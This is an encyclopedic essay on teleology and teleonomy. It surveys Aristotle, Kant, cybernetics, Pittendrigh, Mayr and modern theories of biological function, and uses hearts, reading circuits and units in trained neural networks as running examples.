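# Teleonomy and as-if purpose in evolution, learning and trained systems

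## What does it mean to say that something is for a purpose?

Teleology is the explanation of a thing by the purpose it serves. For example, people say that the heart is for pumping blood, that a reading circuit in the brain is for recognising words, and that a unit in an image-recognition network is for detecting edges. (A unit is one of the simple computing elements that make up the network, and an edge is a boundary between light and dark in a picture.) These statements have the same form, and each sounds like a fact. Yet natural selection shaped the heart, practice at reading shaped the circuit, and an automatic routine of small numerical corrections shaped the unit. On the usual view, none of these processes had such a purpose in mind.

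Biologists often say that a trait or behavior is for something. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996) gives examples ranging from William Harvey's work on the heart in 1616 to modern work on stotting, the stiff-legged leaping of gazelles, whose function may have to do with detecting predators. Few biologists would know how to do without such claims, but there is much less agreement about what they mean.

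### Four meanings of "for"

Something may be for a purpose because someone intended it to serve that purpose. A fork is for holding food because people make and use forks to hold food. If the theologian William Paley was right in 1802 that a benevolent Creator designed hearts to pump, then hearts are for pumping in the same sense. This sense is harder to apply to the network's unit, because engineers wanted a network that would name the objects in photographs, but usually nobody intended this unit, or any other, to respond to edges.

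"For" can also point to a goal that the thing itself pursues. A mammal holds its temperature steady through heat and cold, and a thermostat does something similar for a room. Tugby, in *Teleology*, is willing to count people, snake plants and thermostats as goal-directed systems, but denies that scientists who speak of functions thereby treat all such systems as purposeful agents. This reading is strained for the heart, which just beats and has no goals of its own, though the animal may have some.

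But the beating helps, so being for a purpose can also mean contributing to a larger system. In Tugby's example, the metal strip in a thermostat has the function of gauging temperature as part of a system with a goal. Likewise, the heart's pumping carries oxygen and nutrients to the tissues. The reading circuit contributes to reading, and the unit contributes to labelling pictures. An investigator can establish all this by taking the working system apart, without knowing how it came about. That is how Harvey could say what the heart does more than two centuries before Darwin.

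Finally, "for" may explain why a thing exists. In this sense, "the heart is for pumping" means that hearts exist because they pump. Tugby gives the example of a donkey curling its top lip, which looks like laughter but exposes an organ that senses pheromones in the air. Sensing pheromones has helped donkeys survive, and this helps explain why they have such lips and such an organ.

These meanings often apply to the same thing, but not always. A spare part that never leaves its box was made with an intention but contributes to nothing. River silt contributes to the growth of plants, but it would be odd to say that the silt is there because of the plants. So two people may agree about a unit in a network and still disagree over whether it is "really" for detecting edges. One may be denying that anybody intended it to detect edges, while the other is asserting that detecting edges contributes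 to what the network does.

### How can a result explain what comes before it?

The oldest theory of purposes in nature treats them as a kind of cause. In *Physics (Selections)*, Aristotle distinguished four kinds of cause, using the word for anything that answers a "why" question. The material cause of a bronze statue is the bronze, and the formal cause is the shape that makes it a statue. The efficient cause is the source of the change, here the art of bronze-casting. The final cause is what the work is for, here the finished statue. In another of Aristotle's examples, a man walks about in order to be healthy, and health is the final cause of his walking.

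When someone walks for their health, the health comes after the walk, and a heart has to grow before it can pump. If the later thing explains the earlier one, the future seems to act on the past. The biologist Ernst Mayr listed this worry among four reasons why teleology remains suspect in biology. The other objections were that it brings in a special life-force, that it is incompatible with mechanism, and that it involves attributing minds to things that have none.

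When a mind is involved, it is easy to explain how something can exist for the sake of a later result. In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant gives the example of a house built to be rented out. The house produces the rent, but the owner thought of the rent first, and that thought led them to build the house. The cause still comes before its effect, because the cause is the idea of the rent. The difficulty arises only with things like hearts, where there seems to be no such idea.

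Tugby thinks the worry about backwards causation rests on a misunderstanding. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. In that case there is no future cutting to affect the knife, so the function must have to do with what the knife is like now. This seems right, but it does not explain what makes a present capacity a function, or how a capacity could account for the existence of the thing that has it. Tugby grants that unrealised functions leave hard questions about goal-directedness.

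Aristotle explained purpose in nature without appealing to a planning mind. Plato had traced the order of the world to a divine craftsman who worked from eternal models, but Aristotle placed the source of an animal's development within the animal. He observed that spiders and swallows build without deliberating, and argued that it is absurd to deny a purpose merely because one sees nobody deliberate, since a practised art does not deliberate either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*, he named the art of casting, and not the sculptor's wishes, as the efficient cause of the statue because he wanted a model of purposive production that would apply to nature without the psychology.

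Aristotle also answered the objection that teeth, like rain, might not be for anything. On this view, rain falls because vapour rises and cools, not to make the corn grow, and the corn just happens to benefit. Sharp front teeth and broad molars might likewise come up by necessity, and animals that happened to be well put together survived while the others perished, as the earlier philosopher Empedocles had suggested. Aristotle replied that coincidences are rare, but teeth come up in the right places nearly every time. He argued that things happen either by coincidence or for an end, and that such regularity rules out coincidence.

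The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is an argument to the best explanation, not a proof. It depends on chance and purpose being the only available explanations for well-fitted teeth. If some other process could regularly produce such teeth, generation after generation, the argument would no longer support its conclusion, but nobody in the dispute had such a process to offer.

### Kant's "as if"

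In *Critique of Judgment §§75-77*, Kant separated two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that only a cause acting on intentions could have produced organisms. The other is that people, given the kind of understanding they have, can make sense of organisms only by thinking of such a cause. Anyone who asserts that there was an intending cause has to prove it, which Kant held to be impossible because "we do not actually observe purposes in nature as intentional ones". We add them in thought, as a guide to inquiry. Anatomists who dissect an animal, for example, assume that every part of it serves a purpose. They could hardly proceed otherwise, but in Kant's terms the assumption is regulative (it directs research) and not constitutive (it does not state how things are).

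Kant wrote that it is absurd to hope for another Newton who will explain even a blade of grass by laws that no intention has ordered. But he thought it would be just as presumptuous to declare that nature contains no hidden mechanism that could produce one without intention.

It is only partly fair to call Darwin that second Newton, as people often do. Natural selection explains, without appeal to intention, how organisms come to be so well fitted to their lives. But selection needs organisms that already reproduce. Kant was willing to consider that one species might descend from another. He denied that living things could come from matter with no organisation at all, and Darwin's theory doesn't address that question.

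An as-if purpose is one that we ascribe to a thing because it is organised or behaves as though it had a purpose, leaving open whether it does. The phrase is useful, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* raises the question of how we are treating the heart as similar to a designed thing if we do not believe that anyone designed it. Hannah Ginsborg answers that we treat the heart as subject to a standard, which means that it ought to be a certain way, and that this needs no designer. Claus Beisbart thinks that standards are irrelevant and that the similarity lies in how the parts and the whole produce one another. Andrea Gambarotto thinks there is no good answer, because Kant never managed to separate the notion of purpose from that of intention.

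Biologists later tried to free it by changing the word, and "teleonomy", which Colin Pittendrigh coined in 1958, was the result.

### Accidents and failures

Ginsborg's answer depends on the distinction between what something is for and what else it does. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Both effects come from the same contractions, and both can be useful, since a doctor with a stethoscope can learn a lot from the sound. But the heart is for pumping, and the sound is a by-product. Noses hold up glasses, but that isn't what they are for. The male túngara frog's call attracts both females and frog-eating bats, but its function is only to attract females. Any account of function has to draw this distinction.

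The other test of whether something is for a purpose is whether it can fail. Xabier Barandiaran opens *Organizational accounts of malfunction* by remarking that a planet does nothing wrong when its orbit turns out to be unstable and its period stops being regular. A heart that loses its rhythm, however, has failed to do something it was supposed to do.

A function is normative in the sense that a thing can have it and fail to perform it. If having the function of pumping simply meant being able to pump, a heart that had stopped for good would not be malfunctioning, because it would no longer have that function. The philosopher Robert Cummins accepts roughly this consequence, and some later writers agree that biology can manage without the concept of malfunction. Most philosophers who offer theories of function try to keep the concept, but they differ over what sets the standard that a malfunctioning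 thing fails to meet.

A planet's regular motion doesn't set a standard that the planet could fail to meet. Aristotle argued that teeth grow for a purpose because they come up the same way nearly every time, but sunrises are regular too. He explained failure by comparison with the crafts, where a grammarian can make a slip in writing and a doctor can pour out the wrong dose. He thought a deformed animal was likewise a failed attempt at an end. The grammarian's slip is a failure because he was trying to write correctly. Nobody was trying to make the animal, so the standard it fails to meet has to come from somewhere else.

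We can say that something has failed at its purpose without approving of that purpose. A tapeworm's hooks have failed if they don't grip the gut, even though the host is better off. Aristotle tied ends to what is best, and some of his modern followers still do. Tugby deliberately leaves aside whether every statement about function carries a value judgement, and that question doesn't need to be settled here.

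The reading circuit and the network's unit are harder to classify. When a stroke damages the circuit and an adult can no longer read, "malfunction" seems the natural word. But suppose further training leaves the unit responding to patches of colour, and the network still labels pictures as well as before. Ordinary usage doesn't firmly settle whether the unit has failed at its job, now has a different one, or never had a job in the sense that hearts do.

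### Imposed purposes and a thing's own

A fork gets its purpose from people, who could give it a different one by hanging it from a string as a wind chime. Many philosophers have thought that a living thing such as a tree, or a part of one such as a heart, has purposes of its own, regardless of what anyone wants from it.

Aristotle distinguished natural things from artifacts by where change begins. A plant has a source of growth within itself, which a bed, considered as a bed, lacks. He borrowed an example from Antiphon: if a buried bed rotted and sent up a shoot, the result would be wood and not another bed, because the wood's arrangement as a bed came from the carpenter.

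Kant made a similar distinction between being useful to something and existing for its sake. Pines grow well on sand left by an ancient sea, and grass feeds cattle, which in turn feed people. Kant refused to conclude that the sand or the grass exists for that reason, because we would still have to explain why there should be people. He argued that an organism is different because it is "both cause and effect of itself". A tree produces other trees of its kind, and it grows by converting material into its own substance. Its parts also sustain one another, since the tree grows the leaves and will die if it loses them too often. Each wheel in a watch is also there for the sake of the others, but the wheels do not make one another, and a broken watch does not repair itself.

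A trained network falls on the watch's side of that line, because it does not make or repair its parts and people set its overall task. The edge-detecting unit complicates this, since those people did not assign the unit its role in that task. Selective breeding blurs the line for organisms. A dairy cow's udder feeds calves, but farmers have also bred it to yield far more milk than a calf can drink, so it seems to have both a purpose of the cow's own and an imposed one.

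### Selection, plasticity and gradient descent

Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The fitness of a type is roughly the average number of offspring its members leave. Suppose a large population of bacteria starts with equal numbers of two types, and in each generation one type leaves 110 descendants for every 100 the other leaves. The fitter type makes up about 52 per cent of the population after one generation and just over 99 per cent after fifty. No bacterium aimed at this, and no step depended on future events. Inheritance also supplies the regularity that Aristotle found missing in his opponent's account. Animals whose teeth happened to suit their food left more young, which grew the same kind of teeth, so well-placed teeth are now normal.

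Synaptic plasticity works within a single lifetime. It is the lasting change that activity and experience produce in synapses, the junctions at which one nerve cell affects another. In one much-studied pattern, a synapse grows stronger when the sending cell repeatedly fires just before the receiving cell, and weaker when the order is reversed. New synapses also form and old ones disappear. A child learning to read sees the same letters and words many thousands of times, and the accumulated changes leave a patch of visual cortex, usually in the left hemisphere, that responds more strongly to written words than to most other shapes. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so hardly anyone thinks natural selection built this patch for reading. The child and the teacher intended the child to learn to read, but they knew nothing of the synapses.

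Gradient descent is the standard way to train artificial networks. A network's parameters are adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next, and the loss is a single number that measures the network's total error. Gradient descent changes the parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Suppose there is one parameter, x, and the loss is (x − 3)², which is smallest when x is 3. The slope of this loss is 2(x − 3). At x = 1 the loss is 4 and the slope is −4, so the loss falls as x rises. Each step subtracts the slope times a step size, here 0.1, from x, which gives 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4. The loss is now 2.56, and the next step starts from there. Somebody wrote the 3 into the loss, but the update used only the slope at x = 1, not the location of the lowest point. A real network may have billions of parameters, and software calculates a slope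 for each. When engineers train a network on labelled photographs, units that respond to edges regularly appear in the early layers, although the loss depends only on whether the network labels the photographs correctly.

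## How does teleonomy differ from teleology?

For a while, biologists were willing to write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them, because that sounded like teleology. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh thought this caution was mistaken, because saying that the turtle's journey is directed towards egg-laying does not imply that the future egg-laying causes the journey. In a 1958 essay on adaptation, he suggested calling all end-directed systems "teleonomic", so that biologists could say that a turtle came ashore to lay its eggs without seeming to believe that ends cause things to happen.

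The caution was a reaction to earlier theories. Early in the twentieth century, the embryologist Hans Driesch explained the growth of embryos by an "entelechy", a guiding factor outside physics and chemistry, and the philosopher Henri Bergson attributed evolution to a life force. Hardly any biologists believed in such things by 1958, but talk of ends still brought them to mind. Pittendrigh himself blamed Aristotle, who he thought had taught that ends bring about their own means. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, points out that Aristotle did not teach this and kept the final cause separate from the efficient cause, so his biology would count as teleonomic in Pittendrigh's sense. Pittendrigh's proposal doesn't depend on this historical mistake.

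### Describing an end without explaining it

Hennig thinks the core of the proposal is to separate describing something by its end from explaining it. Keeping the two apart is useful because people had to notice that eyes are suited to seeing and fins to swimming before anyone could explain such adaptations by natural selection. Paley and Darwin could agree about what each part of the eye does while disagreeing about how eyes came to exist. If the description had already included a Creator, Darwin would have had to describe the eye again before he could explain it.

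The social psychologist Floyd Allport used the word in this way before Pittendrigh, applying "teleonomic" in 1937 to a method of describing people. Psychologists often explained behaviour by traits, saying for example that someone acted aggressively because of an aggressiveness inside them. Allport thought that a trait was only a convenient way of predicting what the person would do next. He wanted psychologists to describe what a person was habitually trying to do, and to leave out any inner force behind it. Such a description might lead to a law of that person's behaviour, which explains the "-nomic", from the Greek word for law. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds no evidence that Pittendrigh knew of Allport's work.

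Hennig prefers Allport's version, and tries to say which ends belong in a teleonomic description. Suppose someone swings an axe to chop wood, and chops wood to make firewood. While she swings the axe, she is already chopping wood and making firewood. An observer can see both in the act, so both belong in the description. She may want the firewood for a fire, but she is not making a fire yet, so that end does not belong. This test is awkward for Pittendrigh's own example, because a turtle halfway up the beach is perhaps nesting but isn't laying eggs yet, so laying eggs would be left out of the description.

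Hennig also points out that almost every description of a process refers to an end. Saying that a vase is falling over, for example, refers to a state the vase has not yet reached, lying on its side. If referring to such a state is enough to make a process teleonomic, then a stone's fall is teleonomic too, and the term no longer distinguishes the behavior of organisms such as turtles from that of stones.

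### Purpose as the correction of errors

Pittendrigh thought that engineers had made talk of ends respectable by building machines that seek them. He had in mind the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who spent part of the Second World War trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the device had to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as a system acting to reduce the difference between its current state and a goal. This idea became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

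The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth set out the idea with Wiener and Bigelow in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They considered only a thing's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. They called active behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation to some other object or event, though they admitted that this was vague. They kept the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, where the difference between the thing's present state and the goal guides what it does next. A target-seeking torpedo behaves in this way. A clock does not, because its movement has no particular final condition. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for the snake to correct on the way.

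One of their examples is a machine that steers towards a moving light. Suppose the light is 40 degrees to the machine's left, and every second the machine turns by half the angle between its heading and the light. The error shrinks from 40 degrees to 20, then 10, then 5. If the light moves, the machine starts correcting the new error. Each turn depends on the error at that moment, so nothing in the future has to act on the machine.

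Now suppose the machine turns by two and a half times the angle. It swings through 100 degrees and ends up 60 degrees to the other side of the light. The next turn leaves it 90 degrees off, and the one after that 135. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared growing swings like these with the movements of patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordination. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movements.

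The definition soon drew objections, several of which Nahas recounts. The philosopher Richard Taylor pointed out that a clock that happened to break down at midnight on 1 January would have reached a definite relation to another event, and so would count as purposeful. This counts against the broad definition but not the narrower one, since the clock was not correcting any error. A harder case is someone searching for a pin in a room that has none, because no signal from the pin can be guiding the search. One could say that the searcher has an internal record of what a pin looks like, but that requires looking inside the searcher, which the definition was meant to make unnecessary.

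A faulty thermostat raises another problem for the definition. Suppose the dial is set to 20 degrees, but a bent metal strip makes the thermostat hold the room at 23. Judged only by its inputs and outputs, it corrects every departure from 23 degrees, so 23 is its goal and nothing is wrong. The standard it fails to meet comes from the people who made it and set the dial, and the definition leaves them out. The philosopher Hans Jonas similarly complained that the cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with carrying one out.

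### Four definitions

Pittendrigh, who coined "teleonomy", never defined it very exactly. He thought that anything organised, whether a room, an army or an animal, must be organised with respect to some goal. Living things differ in that their goals are survival and reproduction, and natural selection has built up the inherited information behind their organisation.

In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation* (1966), the evolutionary biologist George Williams used "teleonomy" to name a branch of biology whose practitioners would begin by asking what a thing's function is. He wanted stricter rules for answering that question. He disagreed with Pittendrigh's view that an observer can see a trait's immediate end directly, noting that people had listened to birds for centuries without fully understanding what song is for, and had mistaken the enlarged fins of the "flying" gurnard for wings. Williams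 proposed that biologists call an effect a function only when they can rule out chance as the explanation, however useful the effect may be. Under this rule, biologists can say that turtles come ashore to lay eggs, but not that lemmings plunge into the water to die.

Ernst Mayr gave the best-known definition. In *The Idea of Teleology* (1992), he calls a process or behaviour teleonomic if it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". A program is coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. It is material and exists before the process starts, so the cause comes before the effect. Some programs are completed by experience. A gosling, for example, is ready to follow a parent but learns what to follow from what it meets after hatching.

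Mayr contrasted these processes with "teleomatic" ones, which reach an end point simply because of natural laws. A stone falls until it hits the ground, and a hot piece of iron cools until it is no warmer than its surroundings. Such processes don't have a goal, and it makes no sense to ask what they are for.

The molecular biologist Jacques Monod, in his book *Chance and Necessity* (1970), applied the word to living things themselves, which he described as objects with a purpose or project. The project is to pass on the hereditary information of the species from one generation to the next. Monod gave teleonomic value to anything that helps with this, even indirectly, including the play of young mammals.

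The table applies the four definitions to the same cases. Some of the verdicts follow from the definitions but are not stated explicitly in the sources.

| Definition of teleonomy | Falling stone | Thermostat | Developing embryo | Evolution as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittendrigh: a feature of end-directed systems | No, it is not organised for anything | Yes | Yes | No, a population is not organised in this way |
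| Williams: the study of adaptation | Outside the subject, since physics is enough | Outside it, but a useful analogy | Part of the subject | Not an adaptation, though selection explains adaptations |
| Mayr: a feature of processes that run on a program | No, it is teleomatic | Only an analogy | Yes | No, it has no program |
| Monod: a feature of living things and whatever serves their project | No | No, although it has an end | Yes | No, it is not a living thing |

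Of these examples, the definitions differ only on the thermostat, but they also differ on things that don't move. A turtle's shell protects the turtle just by being hard. Pittendrigh and Monod would call it teleonomic, and Williams would want to study it. Mayr would say that it is adapted but not teleonomic, because he thought that only processes and activities can be directed towards a goal. He complained that Monod had equated teleonomy with adaptation, although one could say the same of Pittendrigh.

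They agree that evolution is not teleonomic, even though it produces things that are. Mayr was willing to call natural selection an optimisation process, but denied that it has a definite goal. Selection starts afresh in every generation, it often leads into fatal dead ends, and the traits it favours keep changing.

### What counts as a program?

Mayr's definition is only as clear as his idea of a program. The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels objected that a stone's fall is as predictable as anything a program controls, so one might as well say that the stone has a program that makes it fall. Ernest Nagel had made a similar point about radioactive decay. Mayr replied that if a stone fell in the mountains and killed someone, Engels would have to say that a program made it kill. This isn't quite fair, because Engels need only say that a program made it fall. Similarly, if a turtle crushes a beetle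 on its way up the beach, we can say that a program controls its walk without saying that the program is for crushing beetles.

Mayr had a better answer, which does separate the turtle from the stone. All uranium decays according to the same laws, because decay depends on properties that all uranium shares. A program, however, is a particular set of instructions, so it can differ between two things made of the same materials.

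Mayr's definition doesn't separate the turtle from every machine. He insisted that the biologist's programs are strictly equivalent to those of information theorists, and that a program's origin doesn't affect whether it counts as one. He was once willing to call some artifacts teleonomic, including loaded dice, but after criticism he decided that they are only analogous to teleonomic things. A thermostat with a metal strip may not have a program in his sense, but one that runs on a computer chip surely does, so by his own definition its behaviour ought to be teleonomic.

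Mayr also came to count more and more things as programs. Besides the genetic program, he described "somatic" ones, such as the one in a male turkey's nervous system that controls his courtship display. Each stage of an embryo was, so to speak, a program for the next. He suggested that adapted features might also count as somatic programs, which would make the turtle's shell teleonomic after all. Since too little was known about how genetic programs work, biologists had to infer a program from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. This makes it hard to use programs to decide which behaviour is goal-directed.

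Hennig has a different objection, which would stand even if biologists knew exactly what a program was. Pittendrigh wanted a word for end-directed things whatever their explanation, but Mayr built one explanation into the definition. If biologists found that no program controls bone growth, Mayr's definition would require them to stop calling it teleonomic, even though it would look just as end-directed as before. Hennig adds that a real heart and an artificial one have the same function for different reasons. Likewise, two processes may be directed in the same sense even if their direction has different causes.

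### Why the word lost ground

In 1987 the behavioural scientist Nicholas Thompson observed that "teleonomy" had not caught on as a name for the study of goal-directed processes. By then writers had used it to mean a property of systems, a property of processes, a branch of biology and the fundamental project of life. Anyone who used the word had to explain which meaning they intended, and could usually have made the same point without it.

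The word had also lost its original appeal by the 1970s, when few people suspected biologists who studied adaptation of believing in life forces. The new dispute was about how many traits are adaptations. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued in 1979 that biologists were too quick to assume that every trait had been useful. Pittendrigh's idea of teleonomy didn't help resolve this dispute, because he had treated organisation and adaptation as practically the same thing, which settles the question by definition.

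Meanwhile, philosophers were working out how something could exist because of what it does. Larry Wright and others turned from the goals of whole systems to the functions of their parts, and argued that hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. This explains a thing by its effects without backwards causation, since those effects lie in the past. Mayr had insisted in 1961 that evolutionary biologists ask "how come?" and not "what for?". But if biologists can answer both questions by citing the history of selection, they don't need to avoid the second one, or to use the word "teleonomy" to distance themselves from teleology.

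The word "teleonomy" still has some use. People use "teleology" both for a kind of explanation and for the end-directed things that need explaining, and "teleonomy" could refer to the things alone. The gain is small, though, because context nearly always makes clear which one a writer means. If the word stays in use, it is probably most convenient to define it broadly, as end-directedness that comes from natural causes, such as selection or a control mechanism, and implies no foresight or intention. This definition keeps Pittendrigh's disclaimer but drops Mayr's reference to programs. Hennig could fairly object that mentioning natural causes puts some explanation back into the description.

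### The revival

The biologist Peter Corning has led an attempt to bring teleonomy back, this time as one of the causes of evolution. In 2014 he argued that living things actively participate in evolution and have played a major part in determining its direction, which he calls "teleonomic selection". This was followed by a Linnean Society conference and then a book, *Evolution "On Purpose"* (2023), which Corning edited with Stuart Kauffman, Denis Noble and others. Corning and his co-editors conclude that the teleonomy of living systems is not merely apparent.

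A beaver's dam, for example, turns a stream into a pond, where beavers do better if they swim well and can stay underwater longer. The dam therefore changes which inherited differences among beavers matter. The beavers' goal-directed activity is thus a cause of later natural selection as well as a result of past selection. Corning thinks Mayr obscured this by separating "proximate" causes, such as the bodily changes that set a bird off on its migration, from "ultimate" causes, the evolutionary reasons the species migrates at all.

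Mayr and other Darwinians would probably have agreed about the beavers, because natural selection depends on differences in survival and reproduction, and what animals do affects both. Mayr distinguished two answers to the question of why a bird migrates, and this distinction is compatible with selection having acted on differences in how birds migrate. If Corning is claiming only that goal-directed activities affect fitness, the claim is true but not new.

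In 2011, Kevin Laland and colleagues made the more interesting claim that the effects run in both directions and that simple models of selection miss some of the results. For instance, a dam may outlast the beavers that built it, so that later generations adapt to the work of earlier ones and evolution lags behind changes in the environment. The evidence on how much this matters over long periods is mixed so far. A 2017 study of fruit flies found that genetic variation in the wings of a single species was strongly correlated with differences that evolved across the whole family over forty million years. That suggests that standard genetic models can apply over longer periods than many people had thought, at least for wings. Biologists can investigate such effects under the names of behaviour, plasticity and niche construction (organisms altering their own surroundings), and it is not clear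 what they would gain by calling them all teleonomic.

"Teleonomic selection" does not imply that evolution itself has a goal, only that it can depend on activities that do. A beaver's building is directed towards a dam, or perhaps a safe place to live, but not towards better swimming in its distant descendants.

Nahas also wants biologists to treat organisms as agents, but he thinks teleonomy leaves the agent out. A thermostat, like a fork, gets its purpose from people. But not every purpose can be given in this way, because the giver must have purposes of its own. Cyberneticians and defenders of teleonomy modelled organisms on machines like the thermostat, and in Nahas's view they never said whose purposes an organism's goals are.

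This is a serious objection to anyone who claims, as Mayr did in 1974, that programs solve the problem of teleology. Natural selection cannot supply the purpose, since it doesn't want anything. The objection has less force against Pittendrigh, who wanted to describe the turtle and did not claim to explain where its purposes come from. It also assumes that a purpose must belong to an agent, which a defender of purely as-if purposes would deny.

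## What gives a trait a function that it can fail to perform?

Many philosophers think that natural selection can set a standard for hearts to meet, even though it has no goals. Others base the standard on what hearts now do for the organisms that have them.

A leaking heart valve is a useful case for comparing these views. The aortic valve sits between the heart's main pumping chamber and the artery that takes blood to the body. It opens when the chamber contracts and shuts when the chamber relaxes, so the blood can't run back. Suppose disease has stiffened a patient's valve so much that it can no longer shut. The heart still pumps, though badly, because 40 of the 100 millilitres of blood it pushes out with each beat run back before the next. Most people would say that the valve is malfunctioning. A theory of function should explain why they are right or give a reason to think they are wrong.

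### Being there because of an effect

Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. People have aortic valves because the valves stop blood from running back, and the blood doesn't run back because the valves are there. The sound of a valve shutting is only a by-product, since the sound is not why people have valves. Wright wanted his formula to cover tools as well as organs, and to suit creationists as well as Darwinians, so he did not specify what kind of history had to connect X's effect to X's presence.

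The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a counterexample that this generality allows and that Wright came to accept. A man grips a metal pole and cannot let go because an electric current is running through him. His grip lets the current through, and the current keeps him gripping. Both conditions hold, so the function of his grip would be to let him be electrocuted. In 2010 Wright responded by requiring that the effect be a "virtue", which in cases of natural selection means an adaptive effect.

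The formula also has difficulty with malfunction. The patient's valve does not stop blood from running back, so preventing backflow is not a result of this valve's being there. The valve therefore seems to have no function that it could fail to perform. Wright could reply that the formula is about aortic valves in general, but then he would need to explain why a fact about other valves sets a standard for this one.

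### The effects that selection favoured

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander trace an organ's function to what earlier organs of the same type did. Neander (1991) defines an organ's proper function roughly as whatever organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors, or their relatives, to reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a broader definition that also covers words, tools and learned behaviour. Roughly, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function, and it exists partly because they performed it.

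The patient's valve gets its function from its ancestry, not from what it can do now. In the distant past, some animals had flaps of tissue that kept their blood moving in one direction. They survived and reproduced better as a result, and the genes that built the flaps spread. Since then, animals with badly leaking valves have tended to leave fewer offspring, which has kept the genes common. The patient inherited copies of these genes, and the valve grew under their influence. Its function is to stop backflow because selection favoured its lineage for doing so. Disease has taken away the valve's ability to shut but can't change its ancestry, so the valve still has the function and fails to perform it.

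According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who rely on such functions usually regard the resulting standard as a fact about history, and don't think it implies that anybody ought to repair the valve. Someone who thinks a real norm has to give people reasons to act may say this is not a norm at all. But the theory still distinguishes a valve that fails from one that merely does something unusual, which is what biologists and doctors seem to need from it.

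Critics pointed out that Harvey discovered what the heart is for without having heard of natural selection, and concluded that selection can hardly be part of what "function" means. Millikan agrees that it is not part of the ordinary meaning. Her definition is like the statement that water is H₂O, which identifies what water is, although people talked about water for thousands of years without knowing its composition. Neander thought Millikan had conceded too much. In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander defends conceptual analysis, but she analyses the concept that present-day biologists use, which Harvey did not have to share.

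Another objection concerns the phrase "of the same type". If an aortic valve is by definition something that stops backflow, then the patient's stiffened flap is not an aortic valve, and so can't be a malfunctioning one. Paul Davies argued on these grounds that the selected-effects theory makes malfunction impossible. Neander and Alex Rosenberg answer that one should first trace a part's line of inheritance, then divide that line wherever selection for a particular effect began or ended. The flap belongs to the same stretch of the line as its healthy ancestors, whatever it can do now. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction defended*, instead sets two conditions for belonging to a functional kind, one of which concerns the part's structure. Either answer seems good enough for the valve, which is still easy to recognise even though disease has changed its shape.

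Dividing the line of inheritance also helps with parts that have lost their old functions. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but nothing is wrong with a penguin that can't fly. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths therefore proposed that only fairly recent selection gives a trait its function. This leaves open how recent the selection must be, and what happens when a population has no variation left for selection to work on. Peter Schwartz suggested that a trait keeps its function through such a period if it remains useful. That seems sensible, but it means the theory no longer relies on selection alone.

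### Functions without a standard

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected the assumption, shared by Wright and most earlier writers, that a thing's function explains why it is there. In his view, scientists cite functions to explain how a larger system can do what it does. A factory can produce cars because each station on the assembly line can do one simpler job, and the jobs are organised in the right way. A station's function is the job that figures in this explanation.

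His definition makes functions relative to an explanation of this kind and doesn't refer to evolutionary history. Suppose A is an analysis of how a system s is able to do ψ. Then a part x has the function of doing φ in s, relative to A, if x can do φ in s and A adequately explains the system's ability to do ψ partly by citing x's ability to do φ. For example, in a healthy person, s is the circulatory system, ψ is carrying oxygen around the body, x is the aortic valve and φ is shutting after each beat.

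This definition may seem to let anything have a function, since any effect contributes to something. The heart, for example, contributes to the total noise of the circulatory system. Cummins replied that this kind of analysis is worth giving only when the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and when the parts' organisation explains much of what the system does. The heart's contribution to the total noise hardly meets these conditions, since it only adds sound to sound. But he admitted that this is a matter of degree, and accepted that the heart functions as a noise-maker if its sound helps to explain something about a person's psychology.

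The valve is a bigger problem, because the definition requires a part to be able to perform its function. The patient's heart can still pump a little, so pumping may remain its function, but the valve can't shut, so shutting is not its function. The valve can still let 40 millilitres of blood back into the chamber at each beat, which over the years stretches the chamber and weakens the heart. A cardiologist who analyses how hearts come to fail will cite this ability, and the process is complicated enough to be worth analysing. Relative to that analysis, letting blood back is the valve's function. The definition gives no reason to say that the valve's job is to shut and that it fails when it lets blood back.

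Cummins accepted this, and others, including Davies and Arno Wouters, agree that biologists can attribute functions without a concept of malfunction. This view is more plausible for palaeontology than for physiology or medicine. Palaeontologists can work out from fossil bones how an extinct animal could have moved its jaw, usually without knowing much about which of its ancestors selection favoured, or why. But physiologists and doctors regularly compare diseased organs with healthy ones, and the comparison probably helps them understand both.

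More recently, Brandon Conley has tried to add malfunction to the causal-role theory. According to Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, he defines malfunction as failure to play the role that similar items play in similar systems. The patient's valve then malfunctions because it fails to shut as other people's valves do. This definition matches what most people would say, but it drops Cummins's requirement that a thing be able to perform its function.

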